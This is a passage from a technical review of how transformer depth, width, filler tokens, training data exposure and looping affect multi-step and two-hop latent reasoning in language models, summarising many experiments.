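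Ravfogel and colleagues prove that any model without a chain of thought must meet a size requirement of this kind, either in its layers' weights or in its representations, although their bound is loose between the two extremes. The bound concerns size rather than depth, so it doesn't prove that k layers are necessary. A single layer is enough for any number of hops if the model can write out each intermediate answer.

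A model of a given depth can therefore probably chain together many more facts from its prompt than from its weights. A model with 80 layers could follow an enormous number of links in its prompt, but if each retrieval from the weights took ten layers, it could retrieve only eight facts in sequence.

### Why the theorems don't explain two-hop failures

Even so, dozens of layers should be enough for two retrievals. The TC0 results apply as inputs grow without limit, so they don't restrict what a model can compute for a fifteen-word question. The theorems about stored facts don't rule out two hops in a large model either.

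GPT-4o did far better on SOCRATES when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so a shortage of layers alone is also unlikely to explain its failures. Storing facts only in particular layers could still cause failures, but that depends on where the model stores them as well as on how many layers it has.

### What training finds

Even when a theorem proves that suitable weights exist for a network, training may not find them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity perfectly whenever every two connected points are joined by a path of at most 3^L links, which is nine links for two layers.

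The researchers then trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points. Each chain has nine links, which is within the theoretical limit. Adding layers did not help.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the training data. When too many training graphs contain paths longer than the network can follow, it does better by guessing that two points are connected if both have many neighbours. When they removed those graphs, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the correct algorithm. So a limit on depth can also affect problems within the limit if training includes too many problems beyond it.

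Results on other tasks are similar. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on separate chains. In a review of earlier work, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that transformers can easily express repeated composition, but that training by small weight adjustments often fails to teach them to do it. Theorists have only recently begun to prove why this happens.

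### Are current models near the limit?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps language models can plan without writing anything down. Each prompt describes a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre, and gives a target at the end of one branch. The model must name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path. The researchers trained each model on a single branch length and gave it feedback only on the final answer.

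A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to trace three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven with examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches.

Training seems to limit these models more than depth does. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, while models trained on five steps could go on to solve problems with up to eight. The networks could evidently carry out the longer computation, but they didn't learn it from the longer problems alone. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of short and long problems. For comparison, eight layers would be enough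 for 127 links in Sanford and colleagues' task, although the two tasks are not identical.

Greenblatt found that adding filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately. Filler gives every layer more positions to use in parallel but adds no layers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also distinguishes parallel from serial computation, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If Opus 4.5 could solve a problem only with filler, the problem didn't need more layers than the model already had. Some of the 49% it still got wrong may have needed more layers.

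The gains can be much larger on simpler tasks. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions they had to answer without written reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Short systems of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| Adding two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
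| Finding a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

On the equations, the researchers could detect intermediate values in DeepSeek V3's layers. These values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. This fits the theory that filler adds room for parallel work but no extra serial steps. Filler before the question did not help, as expected in a left-to-right model, where those positions can't receive information from the question.

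When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two recalled numbers despite having filler, both numbers were usually detectable in its layers but their sum was not, so the model had retrieved the facts without combining them. Brauer and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 480B, another very large model. Filler raised its score by about four points on the letter task and not at all on addition, so filler doesn't help every model of this size.

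## Does depth help compositional generalization more than width?

At the same number of parameters, deeper transformers usually handle new combinations better than wider ones, but most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. Theory gives a reason to expect some advantage, since no practical amount of width can replace missing layers on tasks with many serial steps. The theory doesn't establish whether the usual tests of compositional generalization need that many steps.

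### Trading layers for width

Adding layers also adds parameters, so a deeper model might do better only because it is larger. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this problem by narrowing the feed-forward networks as they added layers. A feed-forward network expands each token's list of numbers into a longer list, then compresses it again. The researchers shortened only the expanded list.

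If d is the length of a token's list and f is the length of the expanded list, each layer has about

4d² + 3df

parameters. The first term counts the attention module and the second counts the feed-forward network. (The paper's own formula has 2df, but the layer sizes it lists fit 3df.) With d = 768, a shallow, wide model and a deep, narrow one can have exactly the same total:

| | Shallow and wide | Deep and narrow |
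|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 32 |
| Expanded length f | 17,408 | 128 |
| Attention parameters per layer | 2,359,296 | 2,359,296 |
| Feed-forward parameters per layer | 40,108,032 | 294,912 |
| Parameters in all layers | 84,934,656 | 84,934,656 |

Each model has another 49 million or so parameters for representing tokens, which brings the total to about 134 million.

In this calculation, attention accounts for 6% of the layer parameters in the shallow model and 89% in the deep one. An advantage for the deep model could therefore come partly from having 16 times as many attention modules, as well as from running more steps in sequence.

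### The first few layers matter most

Petty and colleagues built models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. The smallest models had one to seven layers, and the others had one to 32. They pretrained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it separately on four tasks. Two were COGS and COGS-vf, a version of COGS with a simpler, variable-free output notation. The third, GeoQuery, requires turning questions about American geography into database queries, and the fourth requires rewriting active English sentences in the passive. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole output matched the target.

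The 134-million-parameter models had the following accuracy on the generalization tests, with one run for each figure:

| Layers | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 26.3% | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 71.1% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 59.3% |
| 6 | 74.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 49.4% |
| 12 | 73.0% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| 32 | 75.7% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 94.8% |

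Accuracy levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on COGS-vf and GeoQuery, regardless of model size. More layers improved accuracy on the passive sentences, but erratically. Among the largest models, the four-layer model scored 89.8% and the six-layer model scored 18.8%.

Extra layers helped more than extra parameters on COGS. With two layers, increasing the model from 134 million to 374 million parameters raised the score from 65.5% to 66.2%. Going from two layers to six at 134 million parameters added almost nine points.

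The plateau on COGS-vf is weak evidence about the value of depth, because the models were already close to the 86% that a model can reach without handling any new structure. Petty and colleagues analysed new words and new structures separately and found that almost all of the benefit of depth was on new words. Even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed on new structures.

A shortage of layers is therefore a poor explanation for the failures on new structures. Increasing depth from two layers to 32 did not fix them, whereas extra training examples had already brought T5-base close to a perfect score on COGS. The limit account would need a bound other than depth to explain this gap.

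### Separating depth from better language modelling

Deeper models also predicted ordinary text better, which could have helped them on the four tasks. Petty and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens higher probability. For models with 134 million parameters, perplexity fell from 33.6 with one layer to 18.1 with 12 layers, then rose to 19.2 with 32 layers.

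To remove this advantage, the researchers fine-tuned each deeper model from the earlier point in pretraining where its perplexity matched a shallow model's final perplexity. They then repeated the comparison with other shallow models as the reference. On COGS, the deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers.

Deeper models also fitted the fine-tuning data better, so a second comparison measured each model's accuracy on new combinations when it reached the same loss on familiar ones. The deeper models again did better.

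These checks make it unlikely that depth helps only by improving language modelling or in-distribution accuracy. But each condition was run only once, and two models with equal perplexity can still have learned different things. Neither check can separate the effect of extra serial steps from that of extra attention modules.

A newer comparison of larger models also favours depth. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two models, each with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters, trained with the same amount of compute. The 36-layer model consistently outperformed the wider nine-layer one. The comparison measured general performance, so it doesn't show that the deeper model was better at new combinations in particular. The developers had also not yet established where the benefit of depth stops.

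### Do large models use their later layers?

If large models use their extra layers for minor adjustments, adding layers may do little for problems with several steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined how layers are used, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' output changed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction but had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. They concluded that the second half mostly refines a prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for further use.

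They also found no sign that the model relied more on later layers for questions with more hops or for harder mathematics problems. To compare models of different depths, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative position matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

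Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to models of up to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures finds the layer where updates switch from mainly erasing information to strengthening what is already there. On school mathematics problems, this switch happened at layer 20 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct and layer 46 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The proportion was almost the same, but the larger model had more than twice as many layers before the switch. The measure can't show whether the larger model used the extra layers for more steps or for smaller ones.

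Such measures are also unreliable. When Hu and colleagues tested one small reasoning model on the same problems, one method placed the change at layer 1 and another at layer 23, and they acknowledge this instability. Whether a layer looks dispensable also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle and deep layers seriously damaged reasoning and text generation, while retrieval depended mostly on shallow layers.

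More controlled questions gave some evidence that models do adapt their use of depth. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, used stories containing chains of two to ten family relations. For example, if Ana's son is Ben and Ben's sister is Cora, the model must identify Cora as Ana's daughter. Every answer was a single token, so the researchers could study one forward pass. They converted each layer's activations directly into a prediction to see at which layer the right answer emerged. In several of the larger models, accuracy began to rise a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

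The pattern was clearer after the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of smaller models on the task. These models solved longer chains in later layers, but their accuracy dropped on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models ran out of layers. Models with the same number of layers did not have this problem when the researchers trained only small additions to the attention modules, so depth alone did not determine where accuracy dropped.

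Csordás and colleagues also found that transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used later layers for later steps in the four examples they examined. Fine-tuning a Llama model usually didn't produce this behaviour. If ordinary pretraining leads models to use their layers in a fixed way, generalization gaps on multi-step problems could persist even as developers add layers, because of the training method rather than the architecture.

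### When more layers do help

Depth had a much larger effect in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), an experiment on logical deductions of up to six steps. Models with eight layers were less reliable when they answered directly than when they wrote a chain of thought. Increasing the number of layers to 128 closed that gap with the same amount of training data.

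This supports the limit account's claim that missing serial steps can cause errors, but the result covers only the deduction lengths used in training. Six steps also don't obviously require 128 layers, so the extra depth may instead have made each step more reliable or made a solution easier to find.

### Storing facts is different from combining them

Memorizing facts seems to need much less depth. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny transformers on random facts made of a subject, a relation and an object. They searched for the largest set that each model could memorize perfectly. At a width of eight, the average was:

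| Layers | Facts memorized |
|---|---|
| 1 | 730 |
| 2 | 1,580 |
| 4 | 2,560 |
| 8 | 3,290 |
| 16 | 4,850 |

A model with sixteen times as many layers stored less than seven times as many facts. Doubling the width of a single-layer model to 16 was enough to store 12,480 facts.

Width looks better here partly because the model also stores information in its token table, which has a row for every entity. A wider model has longer rows, and a larger set of facts needs more rows. With the token table included, the 16-layer model stored about 1.9 bits per parameter and the wide one-layer model about 2.2. The fixed training budget may also have hurt the deeper models, which took longer to converge and were less stable.

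According to the limit account, one way a gap could widen with size is that a wider model can learn more individual facts without gaining any steps for combining them.

### Why the gains level off

Some tasks may need only a few steps. This would explain why performance on COGS plateaued at about the same depth in models of very different sizes. But it can't be the only reason extra depth stops helping, because performance sometimes falls when a model gets deeper.

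Petty and colleagues identified one cause of such falls. When a feed-forward network's hidden layer becomes narrower than the token's vector, the network has to discard information. Perplexity began to worsen at about the depth where this happened. A model with a fixed parameter budget can therefore have too many layers, even if the task would benefit from more steps.

Deep transformers can also be hard to train well. In the usual design, each layer adds an update to a vector that passes through the network. Suppose every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. After 100 layers, the vector has length √100 = 10, so the next update is only a tenth as long as the vector it changes. Later layers therefore tend to have little effect, a problem researchers call the curse of depth.

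In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by rescaling the list between blocks of layers and adding back an earlier block's output. At their reference budget, a standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much computation as their modified one to reach the same loss. Adding new layers partway through training raised this figure to 1.55, and the advantage grew with scale. Some of the apparent limit on depth therefore comes from how developers build and train deep models. But Chen and colleagues measured language modelling and general benchmarks, so it is unclear whether these changes improve compositional generalization.

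### Tests with a known number of steps

None of the four tasks in Petty and colleagues' experiment has a known minimum number of serial steps. The number of hops in a family story isn't a reliable minimum either, because a model can often ignore a link between siblings without changing the answer. Even on a chain with no such shortcuts, a model can cover eight links in three rounds by pointer doubling.

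*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves bounds on what any transformer can achieve without the content of its chain of thought, regardless of training. In its experiments, accuracy fell to the bound once the input became too long for the model's depth. A model that scores well below such a bound has failed to learn something its architecture allows.

Researchers could use tasks like these to vary the number of steps separately from the novelty of the combination. If a model solved new examples of familiar four-step combinations but failed on new four-step combinations, too few layers would be an unlikely cause, unless the model had learned a shortcut for the familiar ones. If accuracy instead collapsed beyond a certain number of steps, and that number rose with depth but not width, the limit account would be the better explanation.

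## Why do models that know two facts fail to combine them?

Models' failures on two-hop questions have two main explanations. The storage hypothesis, a form of the limit account, is that models store each fact only in certain layers (depth-local storage), so the layers holding the second fact have already run by the time the model retrieves the first. The exposure hypothesis, a form of the coverage account, is that the second fact never appeared in training as the second step of a combination. Experiments with controlled training data suggest that the two hypotheses largely describe the same problem.

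### Why the layer matters

Consider again the question of where Ivo Lantry's teacher comes from. On the storage hypothesis, a model answers it in three steps:

1. The lower layers read "Ivo Lantry" and "teacher" and retrieve Petra Solm.
2. Attention passes her representation on to the position where the model has read "home town".
3. The upper layers look up her home town and produce "Quillmouth".

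A direct question about Petra Solm's home town is easier because her name is in the input, so the lower layers can look up the answer straight away. If this fact appears in training only on its own, training does not push the model to store it again in the higher layers.

### The circuit in a grokked transformer

Wang and colleagues traced these steps in an eight-layer transformer. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and set aside 5% of the 40,000 facts. The set-aside facts appeared in training only individually, while the two-hop examples combined facts from the other 95%.

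The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of facts from the 95% was only 9.2% at that point. It needed about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right. On combinations of the set-aside facts, it still scored zero after 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, the researchers replaced one internal state at a time with the state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. By layer 5, the state at the first relation already represented the bridge entity, even while the model was failing on new combinations. This state had little effect on the answer at first, but its effect grew as accuracy improved. The model could therefore identify Petra Solm early in training, and the second lookup developed in the layers above during the rest of training.

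The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts determined how quickly this happened. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping that ratio constant made no difference. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern of success and failure.

The same kind of model did generalize to set-aside facts when the task was to compare two entities, such as by age. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other's result, so both can happen in the lower layers. This is good evidence that the two-hop failure comes from having to do one lookup after the other, not from a general inability to use set-aside facts together.

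### Late bridge entities in released models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same sequence in six released models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They copied a layer's internal state from a two-hop question into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to describe what the state represents. If the model described the bridge entity, they counted the entity as present at that layer.

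The bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer later, as the storage hypothesis predicts. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the model got the two-hop question wrong. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, it first appeared around layer 9 for correct answers and layer 12 for wrong ones. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were layers 27 and 29. These delays are short and leave most of the layers still to run, so they could cause failures only if the model stores the second fact in a narrow band of layers.

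Biran and colleagues then tested whether another pass through the earlier layers would correct the failures. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reran the model from there, a method they call back-patching. In up to 66% of failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

That figure is an upper limit on what back-patching could repair, because the researchers picked the best pair of layers for each question after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has almost 500 possible pairs, and some may have worked by luck. Missing storage is also unlikely to explain every failure. In 33–65% of the failed cases, depending on the model, the researchers could decode the right answer from the end of the question. The models may have found the second fact without using it, or running the state through the model again to decode it may have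 completed an unfinished lookup.

### Does the model learn each fact twice?

If the upper layers need their own copy of each fact, two-hop questions should use up more of a model's storage. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this prediction without looking inside the model. With N people and R relations, naming one person takes log₂ N bits, so each way of answering two-hop questions has a predictable cost. The table works out the cost for 10,000 people and 17 relations, assuming that a model stores 2 bits per parameter:

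| How the model answers | Bits needed | Total bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup, used for both hops | NR log₂ N | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| A separate lookup for each hop | 2NR log₂ N | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| A memorized answer to every two-hop question | NR² log₂ N | 38 million | 19 million |

The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented profiles. When the models answered directly, the amount they learned was most consistent with a separate lookup for each step. When they wrote out the intermediate person first, it was more consistent with one lookup used for both steps, because a chain of thought lets a model reuse the same lower layers.

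The fit is only approximate. If each fact is counted twice, the models approached 2 bits per parameter on two-hop questions. Comparable models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, so the two-hop models may have held somewhat less than two full copies of the facts. Johnston and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to find the bridge entity in the models' internal states. The classifiers did no better on models that generalized than on models that had memorized their answers.

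Tests on held-out questions gave clearer support. Every fact appeared in training as a single question, but the models could use a fact in a new two-hop question only if they had already seen it in the same position, first or second, of another two-hop question. When both facts met this condition, the models could answer questions that paired them for the first time.

When each person had only four relations, some small models memorized two-hop answers one by one until they ran out of capacity, instead of learning to look up one fact and then the other. They would have answered more questions by chaining facts, but they would first have had to give up some memorized answers to learn the single facts.

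### Answers that appear before the bridge

Results on longer questions are harder to fit into this sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Biran and colleagues' decoding method to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was first detectable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge entity was not detectable until layer 5.6, at the position of the person or thing the question starts from. A model that worked strictly hop by hop could not have the answer before the first bridge entity.

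Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers retrieve many potentially relevant facts, including likely final answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. An early answer may therefore be more of a guess than the result of a completed chain. If a question ends by asking for a country's official language, "English" is a reasonable candidate even before the model has identified the country. The researchers used only questions whose individual facts the model had learned, but that doesn't rule out such guesses.

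Corrupting internal states at different positions tested whether the early signal affected the answer. In the older GPT-J, corrupting shallow states near the end of the question did more damage than corrupting those at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, the starting entity mattered much more.

The inversion did not occur on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity appeared at about layer 5 in Llama 3 8B and the answer at about layer 10. So the result challenges the idea that models handle long chains one hop at a time, but not the evidence on two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers needed by small models trained specifically on multi-hop questions grew linearly with the number of hops. Pretrained models, which face many kinds of questions, may rely more on guesses.

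### What exposure does

Karmim and colleagues ran the most direct test of the exposure hypothesis. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth city, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two halves and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own half. The training text stated each fact about every person separately, but only people in one half also appeared in two-hop statements.

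After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They then tested two-hop questions about the remaining exposed people and about the unexposed half:

| Two-hop text in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Bridge left out: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Bridge named: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
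| Both, plus the same facts in a structured notation | 76% | 1% |

Models trained without any two-hop text recalled 97% of single facts in both halves, and larger models did no better on two-hop questions about the unexposed half.

The 76% is weaker evidence of combining facts than it appears. The pretraining text stated two-hop facts outright, and the test questions were new only in that fine-tuning had not included them. A model could have memorized a link between the phrase "Marcus Halloway's friend" and Ashford without ever identifying the friend as Delia Crane. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. Even for exposed people, accuracy was only 1–2% on three-hop questions, which pretraining had not covered.

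Text that names the bridge doesn't teach the model to combine the two facts, because once a sentence has mentioned Delia Crane, the model can predict Ashford from her name with a single lookup. It doesn't have to find the city from "Marcus Halloway's friend". To learn to do that, the model has to be trained on two-hop sentences where it predicts the answer without seeing the bridge.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) finds that it matters where in two-hop training examples a model sees a fact. Researchers removed selected facts from the second position of all these examples. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops, even though it had seen them in other roles. It also learned to use facts earlier if they appeared more often as second hops.

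The model did not need the same exposure for first hops, and could answer questions in which only the first fact had never been part of a combination. The August 2026 study *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found this too, although success came late in training. Johnston and colleagues' models, by contrast, failed when either fact had never appeared in its position in a combination.

The format of the questions may explain the difference. In the August study, a single fact consists of an entity, a relation and the answer, so the model has to retrieve the answer as soon as it reads the relation. A two-hop question starts with the same two tokens, so it triggers the same lookup. Johnston and colleagues wrote their questions in English and ended them with a question mark. Their models could do the lookup for a single-fact question at the question mark, but in a two-hop question the first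 lookup has to happen earlier. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Teaching new facts to pretrained models

Small models trained on artificial data might fail to combine facts because they know little else. Therefore, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The facts named each person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, with 30 paraphrases of each question. Training also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 couples, but only the single facts for another 243.

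The models could recall the individual facts about the 243 couples, and usually combined them when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answers no higher probability than answers taken from other questions.

Balesni and colleagues point out that under the simplest storage hypothesis, where each fact ends up in a random layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time. Accuracy should then be around 50%, which is higher than the observed score. To test storage order directly, they trained layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B on the spouses and layers 12–24 on the birth cities. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions, but the model still failed on the 243 couples.

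Putting the second fact in later layers was therefore not enough. The experiment isn't decisive, because training in stages also damaged recall of the single facts, and the final stage could have moved facts between layers. Each bridge person also appeared in just one two-hop fact, and only among the 450 demonstrated couples. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that these may be too few examples for a model to learn the second lookup.

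The researchers also rewarded Llama 3 8B for representing the spouse in layer 10 when it processed a two-hop question. It learned to do this for the training couples but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

Accuracy did rise above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. When the facts share a document, a model can learn to predict the city directly from the first person, so success there is weaker evidence that it combines facts.

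Models could also combine an invented first fact with a real second one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both.

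Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that pretraining text probably refers to Scala indirectly many times, in phrases such as "the creator of the language", so the model may already have a version of the fact that works as a second hop. The invented fact only has to work as a first hop, which needs less exposure. If this is right, the reverse arrangement, a real first fact followed by an invented second one, should be much harder, but they did not test it.

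### What closed the gap in 2026

Two studies from 2026 closed much or all of the gap for set-aside facts without using those facts in any two-hop training example. Both used eight-layer transformers and data modelled on that of Wang and colleagues.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* first examines what the upper layers learn from single facts. On a single-fact question, the model has retrieved the answer by layer 5. The remaining layers only turn that answer into an output token, and the researchers found that a linear map could reproduce nearly everything these layers did. A linear map at layer 5 worked much less well on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. Training on single facts therefore trains the upper layers to produce an answer, but not to look one up.

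The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts. They supplied the entity and relation as internal states like those the layers receive during a two-hop question, rather than as tokens. This training substantially improved accuracy on questions with a set-aside fact as the second hop, even though it included no combined facts. The other remedy was to run the same block of layers twice, so that both hops could use the same stored facts.

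*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) changed only the training data, showing each fact both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder in front. For example, take the two-hop question "Ivo Lantry, teacher, home town", where the teacher is Petra Solm. The fact about her home town would also appear as "placeholder, Petra Solm, home town", which puts her name where the model forms the bridge entity and keeps the second relation where it is in the question.

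With 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions that combined set-aside facts. It needed three ingredients:

- Set-aside facts had to appear in the placeholder format. Accuracy improved only partly when some of them did not.
- The other facts had to appear in that format too. Without them, the model failed on combinations of set-aside facts.
- Two-hop examples built from the other facts had to remain in the training data. Without them, the model failed on all new combinations.

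The method worked less well on Wang and colleagues' full dataset of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Accuracy rose later and was still below 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the remaining gap, but they lacked the computing power to check.

### Are storage and exposure the same explanation?

The two hypotheses agree about ordinary training, where the upper layers learn a copy of a fact only if it appears as a second hop. On this view, a model fails to combine two facts because it never saw the second one used as a second hop, so its upper layers have no stored copy. Wang and colleagues' circuit and Johnston and colleagues' capacity measurements are both consistent with this explanation.

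The hypotheses differ on what happens if a model gets the upper-layer copy in some other way. Karmim and colleagues call exposure to two-hop text a necessary condition. The August study contradicts that as a general rule, because its models learned to use facts as second hops from training on single facts alone. The October study also contradicts it, because a particular fact didn't have to appear in a two-hop example as long as other facts did. Both results come from small models and may not hold in larger ones.

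In Balesni and colleagues' layer experiment, storing a fact in later layers did not make it usable, which counts against the simplest form of the storage hypothesis. The most likely reason is that a lookup also needs the right kind of input. Their model learned birth cities from questions that named the person. In a two-hop question, the later layers instead receive the representation produced by the first lookup. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a representation suited to writing a name may not work as the input to another lookup. Wang and Sun proposed a similar inconsistency between representations to explain the reversal curse.

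The August study provides evidence that such representations need to match. It replaced the bridge entity's state in a two-hop question with the same entity's state from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after more of these swaps, and its accuracy on new combinations rose at about the same time. This is a correlation, but the success of training the upper layers on internal states supports the same conclusion.

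Most of the results therefore fit a revised storage hypothesis, in which the upper layers need a copy of the second fact that they can look up from the representation the lower layers produce. Training on two-hop examples creates such a copy, and so does training the upper layers directly. The placeholder format may do so too. If a model already has upper-layer copies of ordinary facts for two-hop questions, it could also use them to answer placeholder questions, then store set-aside facts in the same way. That would explain why the ordinary and set-aside facts must share the format. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy and did not look for the copies.

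### Why released models sometimes succeed

Models such as Gemini 3 Pro answer many two-hop questions about real facts without writing out the intermediate step, which seems to conflict with the near-zero scores on questions about invented facts. Under the revised hypothesis, the difference may arise because invented facts appear in training only in the forms that researchers choose, while well-known facts appear in many forms on the web. A sentence such as "the author returned to her home town" can require a model to work out who the author is and then use a fact about her. Frequent training on such sentences could leave usable copies of common facts in the upper layers.

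This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o did better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year because text combines facts about countries more often. But this is hard to check because GPT-4o's training text isn't public.

Shortcuts could also explain some of the success, and a model may use more than one method. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-hop circuits working alongside shortcuts.

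Size could help indirectly, since a larger model has more room for second copies of facts and more layers to use them in. But the controlled experiments provide no evidence that size alone is enough. Larger versions of Wang and colleagues' model still failed on set-aside facts, and GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned facts, though it is far larger than any model in the synthetic experiments. If newer models do better mainly because more facts appear as second hops in their training text, they should still fail on facts they have seen only in isolation.

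## Do looped transformers close the gaps blamed on depth?

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so every fact stored in them is available on every pass. If models fail two-hop questions because each fact is stored only at certain depths, looping should help. It does help in small models trained from scratch, but some looped models still fail even when they have found the bridge entity and stored the second fact.

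### One block, several passes

A looped transformer can reach the depth of an ordinary eight-layer one with only four layers:

1. The block of four layers processes the embeddings of the input tokens, as in an ordinary four-layer transformer.
2. The block's output goes back in as its input, and the same four layers run again with the same weights.
3. After the last pass, the model predicts the output token.

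If f is the block and h⁽ʳ⁾ is the model's internal state after r passes, then

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

A block of L layers that runs R times has an effective depth of L × R layers but only L layers of weights. Users can change R after training. The idea dates to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Many later designs loop only the middle layers and keep separate layers for reading the input and producing the output.

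To answer where Ivo Lantry's teacher comes from, a looped transformer can identify the teacher, Petra Solm, in the first pass and look up her home town in the second. The second pass uses the same layers that would answer a direct question about her, so the model doesn't have to store the fact twice.

### Separating extra steps from shared facts

Looping changes two things at once. It adds serial steps, and it makes every stored fact available on every pass. Researchers separate the two effects with two kinds of unlooped model:

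| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Can a later step reuse a fact from an earlier layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, two passes | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Unlooped, equal parameters | 4 | 4 | Only if the model stores it twice |
| Unlooped, equal depth | 8 | 8 | Only if the model stores it twice |

A looped model that beats only the equal-parameter model may do so because it runs more steps. If it also beats the equal-depth model, which runs just as many steps, sharing the weights must help in some way. But the equal-depth model has more weights, which gives it an advantage on tests of memorized knowledge.

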